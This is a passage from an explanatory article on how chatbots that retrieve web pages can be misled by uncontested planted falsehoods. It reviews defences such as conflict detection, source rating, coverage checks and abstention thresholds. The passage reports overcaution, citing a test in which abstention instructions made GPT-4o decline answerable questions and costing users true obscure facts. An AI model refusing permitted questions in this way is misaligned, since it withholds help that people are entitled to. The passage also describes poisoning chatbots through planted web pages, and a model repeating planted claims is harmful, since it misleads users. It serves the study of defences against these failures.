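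A better-controlled test would plant many harmless claims on comparable obscure topics, publish refutations of a randomly chosen half, and ask every chatbot the same neutral questions before and after the refutations appeared. But it would also add dozens of falsehoods to the web that could not be recalled. Osmanovic Thunström consulted physicians and patients to limit the harm from a single invented disease, and it still appeared in a medical journal.

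## Methods that do not depend on finding a contradiction

Several research groups have built retrieval systems that look for contradictions before answering. These *conflict-aware* systems can improve answers when sources disagree, but they do little about a false claim that nothing contradicts.

### Conflict-aware retrieval

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects conflicts, classifies them, resolves them and then generates an answer. On a set of questions that all came with conflicting evidence, it answered 68.9% correctly, compared with 49.2% for ordinary retrieval. If someone had asked it about hot-dog-eating journalists on the first day of Thomas Germain's hoax, and the search had returned his page and four others that didn't mention his title, the system would probably have found no conflict to resolve.

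1. To detect conflicts, the system compares the five documents in pairs. A small classifier judges each of the ten pairs and passes the doubtful ones to a language model. No pair conflicts, so this step finds nothing.
2. The system would next classify each conflict as a matter of fact, date or opinion, but there is none to classify.
3. To resolve a factual conflict, it scores the documents on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency. Authority counts most, so a man's personal website might have scored badly here. But the scoring starts only after the system finds a factual conflict.
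4. With no conflict on record, the system generates its answer as ordinary retrieval would, from a page that names Germain as champion.

The scoring couldn't have assessed his page alone anyway. It weights each criterion by how much the documents differ on it, and the formula divides by the logarithm of the number of documents, which is zero when there is only one.

ConflictRAG also checks documents against the model's memory. It has the model answer once without the documents and once with them, then compares the two answers. When they disagree, it uses the answer based on the documents. If the model had guessed another journalist's name, ConflictRAG would have found a conflict and still chosen Germain.

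The system in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compares each newly uploaded passage with similar passages from other files, without using the model's memory. A person settles any conflict before the system adds the new passage. In a test with contradictory revisions of documents, the share of affected questions for which the model received altered text fell from 85% to 18%. The system also caught 67.4% of a set of real contradictions between Wikipedia passages. A false document on a new subject would pass the check, because no stored passage disagrees with it. If someone later uploaded a correct document, the system would probably hold it back until a person had compared the two.

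*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that makes more use of the model's memory. It estimates, from 0 to 1, how well the model could answer the question unaided. When the estimate was above 0.7, the model dropped its own answer for the document's only 4% of the time, compared with about 42% when the estimate was below 0.3. This can protect a model from a lone false page. In a test with one Google result per question, a Llama model was 54.8% accurate with the system and 51.2% accurate with the best rival method. But the protection is strongest on subjects the model already knows, and no model knew anything about Germain's championship.

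### Rating the source

A system can judge a source without finding anything that contradicts it. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested several ways to use such judgements on 611 claims for which a Google search had returned both supporting and opposing pages. They took experts' ratings of news sites and, in a second version, had a language model describe the sites that the experts had not rated. The table gives the scores of a Llama 3.1 model, where 100 is perfect and true and false claims count equally:

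| Use of source information | Expert ratings only | Expert ratings and generated descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Discard documents from poor sources | 66.3 | 62.3 |
| Rank credible sources higher | 62.8 | 65.0 |
| Show the model a description of each source | 68.0 | 69.3 |

Describing the source helped a little, but discarding or reranking documents mostly made results worse. Ge and colleagues point out that a credible site may have nothing relevant to a claim, and that a single score loses much of the information in a description. The scores were also unreliable, since the automatic rater chose the correct credibility level out of three about 70% of the time, according to the appendix of *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*.

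Every claim in the study was contested, so the descriptions may have helped mainly by showing the model which of two pages to prefer. They might help less when there is only one page. In the SMeL Test, models could already recognise fan fiction as a poor source but still repeated its claims.

Ranking is also weak when only one page is relevant. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance by a reliability value for its type of source. If personal websites get 0.3 and encyclopedias get 1, Germain's page, with a relevance of 0.9, still outranks an encyclopedia article on hot dogs with a relevance of 0.2, by 0.27 to 0.20. A minimum score of 0.4 would exclude his page, but also an amateur historian's accurate page about a village. In a test on 120 health documents labeled by source type, the method reduced the retrieval of poor documents.

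### What a true claim should have left behind

A system can estimate how much coverage a claim would have received if it were true, then search for that coverage. If a journalist had won a hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, for example, a local paper would probably have reported it, and the organisers would have published the results. Missing confirmation counts against the claim, whereas the argument from silence about refutations treats missing refutations as support.

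Let *q* be the chance that a search finds independent support for the claim if it is true, and *r* the chance if it is false. When the search finds none, the odds that the claim is true should be multiplied by

(1 − *q*) / (1 − *r*)

Suppose the chance of finding support for a false claim, *r*, is 0.02. For the championship, the chance of finding support if the claim is true, *q*, might be 0.8, so finding none should lower an undecided reader's belief from 0.50 to 0.17. For a village library's opening hours, *q* might be only 0.05, because hardly anyone but the library would publish them, so finding no support would leave a belief of 0.95 almost unchanged. Checking for support therefore distinguishes the two cases, which checking for contradictions does not.

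The result depends on how thorough the search is. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) points out that search engines differ in what they index, how they rank it and how up to date it is. If one engine finds an existing report of the championship only half as often as a thorough search would, *q* falls to 0.4, and finding nothing should lower belief only to 0.38. The check also requires an estimate of *q* for each kind of claim, and it is an open question how well language models can supply one.

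Someone who plants a claim can also plant support for it, so a system has to trace pages to their origin before counting them as independent support. Removing copies, as in the experiments on repeated news reports, handles only reused text, so the system also has to follow citations and attributions. This can expose a problem even if nobody has published a refutation. A system that followed the journal article on dark circles back to its source for bixonimania would have reached a paper about "made-up individuals". One that looked for the story that Meta AI attributed to Le Point would have found that the magazine never published it.

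Tracing takes extra searches and fails when pages don't name their sources. It also can't show whether an origin is right, so a system shouldn't reject a claim only because it has a single origin.

### Curated databases

A system can also consult a collection of material that people have already checked. For *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues built such a collection from about 24,000 PolitiFact articles and tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's verdict on a six-point scale. Giving the models summaries of fact-checks raised the best score to 0.90, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4o with web search but no summaries.

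The summaries given to a model included the one for the claim being checked, with its verdict, about 97% of the time. The other 3% of cases are more informative about uncontested claims. DeVerna and colleagues had told the models to answer "Not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant, but the models often gave a verdict anyway.

A database of fact-checks supplies contradictions, so it can't help with a false claim that nobody has checked, but a complete list of real things can. If a medical register lists every recognised disease, bixonimania's absence from it is strong evidence that the disease isn't real, because *q* is close to 1. Business registers and official sports results could serve the same purpose. But a register is this useful only while it is complete, and a newly described disease will be missing at first. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center notes that curated collections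 have to cover many topics, stay up to date and deal with conflicting evidence, which makes them hard to build at scale.

### Warnings about data voids

Google has experimented with warning banners on search results, one for queries with few good matches and another for results that might not include reliable information on the topic. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media, in three rounds between October 2023 and September 2024.

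About 1% of the queries produced a banner, nearly always the one about poor matches. The reliability banner appeared for 0.021% of queries in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third. This banner seems to have disappeared in August 2024, although the average quality of the results had barely changed. Robertson and colleagues trained a model to recognise pages of results that resembled those with the reliability banner. It identified 58 times as many pages as Google had marked in the first round, and 29 times as many in the second. The queries aren't typical searches, so the rates can't be applied to all users.

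Neither banner works well for uncontested claims. The reliability banner appeared mostly when the results came from sites with low quality ratings or the query contained words associated with conspiracy theories. Many obscure sites have no rating, and a question about journalists and hot dogs contains no such words. The other banner appears when the results match the query poorly, but Germain's page matched the question perfectly. A more useful warning would show users how many independent sources support an answer, which requires tracing the sources' origins.

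Warnings generally help people judge poor search results, according to research that Robertson and colleagues cite. But one study found that warning people about sources with unknown reputations may slightly reduce their trust in accurate sources.

### When to assert a claim

None of these checks makes a lone claim certain, so a chatbot must still decide whether to state it. Let *G* be the gain to the user from a right assertion, *L* the loss from a wrong one, and *b* the system's belief that the claim is true. If declining to answer is worth nothing, asserting the claim is worth *bG* − (1 − *b*)*L* on average. This is positive when

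*b* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.75. If the ratio is 19 for a question about a medicine, the threshold is 0.95.

Suppose two claims each start with a belief of 0.50 and nothing contradicts either. The likelihood ratio of silence raises belief to 0.91 for the first claim, where coverage is 0.9, but only to 0.51 for the second, where coverage is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.75, the system should assert the first claim and hedge on the second.

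One way to hedge is to name the single source at the start of the answer, as in "Germain's own website ranks him first". Suppose that this is worth half as much as a plain assertion if the claim is true. If the claim is false, suppose it costs only a sixth as much, because the reader has a reason to be careful. In units of *G*, the average values are:

| Belief | Assert the claim | Name the source first | Decline |
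|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.51 | −0.96 | 0.01 | 0 |

This third option raises the threshold for a plain assertion from 0.75 to 0.83, and 0.91 is still above it. For the second claim, naming the source is barely better than declining. The source has to come first to help the reader, and Meta AI's caveat about the Le Point story came late.

Current models don't apply such thresholds well. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B declined to answer only when its confidence fell below about 39%. That would be the right threshold if the penalty for a wrong answer were just under two thirds of the reward for a right one.

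Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the threshold in the prompt, along with a matching penalty for wrong answers. For a threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so a threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later tested leading models with stated penalties in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Moon reports that four of these models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. At 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four scored worse than a model that declined every question.

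Moon's own tests on small open models show that a high rate of declining can be misleading, because it can result from the wording of the prompt rather than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point.

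A separate program can apply the threshold instead, after adjusting the model's confidence based on questions with known answers. But when Moon derived the adjustment from general trivia questions and applied it to questions about subjects of varying popularity, the program did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than the simple instruction. An adjustment that works on one set of topics may fail on another, which is a particular concern for obscure subjects.

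Training works better. He, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that earlier attempts had failed because the usual method rescales the rewards for each group of answers to a question. If a group contains only two outcomes, such as right and wrong answers, rescaling removes the effect of the penalty's size. Without rescaling, and with a limit on very large penalties, a small Qwen model learned to follow the confidence target in its prompt. Raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it declined from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, which is still below the 90% target.

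These experiments mostly concern answers from memory. When a claim appears on only one web page, the system has to assign it a probability that accounts for the source and for how much coverage the claim would be expected to get. A well-trained threshold can't correct a probability of 0.91 that should have been 0.51.

### The cost to true obscure claims

A chatbot that required a second independent source for every claim would leave out many true ones. A village library's opening hours may appear on only one website, and a single minority-language newspaper may be the only one to report an event. A new finding has one source until someone repeats the work, and a rare disease may be known only from one group's case reports. People who ask about these subjects often have few other places to look.

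The size of this cost depends on how many obscure claims are true. Take 1,000 claims that each come from one page, and suppose a search finds independent support for 20% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones. With the same gains and losses as before, the total values are:

| Policy | 95% of claims are true | 50% of claims are true |
|---|---|---|
| Assert every claim | 800 | −1,000 |
| Assert supported claims, decline the rest | 187 | 70 |
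| Assert supported claims, name the source for the rest | 543 | 25 |

When nearly all claims are true, requiring support loses more than three quarters of the value, because the chatbot withholds 760 true claims to avoid asserting 49 false ones. The objection is therefore right about topics where people have little reason to lie. But asserting everything does great harm when half the claims are false, and it is better than requiring support only when more than about 79% are true.

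Naming the source is a reasonable compromise when a system can't tell honest topics from manipulated ones. It gives up some value on the honest topics but avoids most of the harm on the manipulated ones. These totals depend on readers taking the attribution seriously, and they may stop doing so if a chatbot attaches one to every answer.

An expected-coverage check also rejects fewer true claims that have little support, because it requires only the support that a true claim would normally have. For a rare disease, it would require a case report rather than thousands of patients' accounts. A new finding needs a date beside its source so that readers know others have had little time to test it.

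Automatic source ratings need particular care because they can treat an unknown source like one with a record of publishing falsehoods. The rater's instructions in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* allow it to rate a source "low" if there is virtually no information about it. Small places and minority languages have many such sources. A separate "unknown" rating would avoid this problem.

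General caution can also make a system decline questions that it could answer. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), instructions to abstain when evidence was missing eliminated false answers from GPT-4o, but also made it decline 10% of the questions that it had enough evidence to answer.

An agent can't always hedge by naming a source, because some tasks, such as booking a trip, require it to either act or not. When a booking rests on a single page that nothing else supports, the agent can show the user that page and ask before paying. Checking takes the user a few seconds and saves a wasted journey if the page is wrong.
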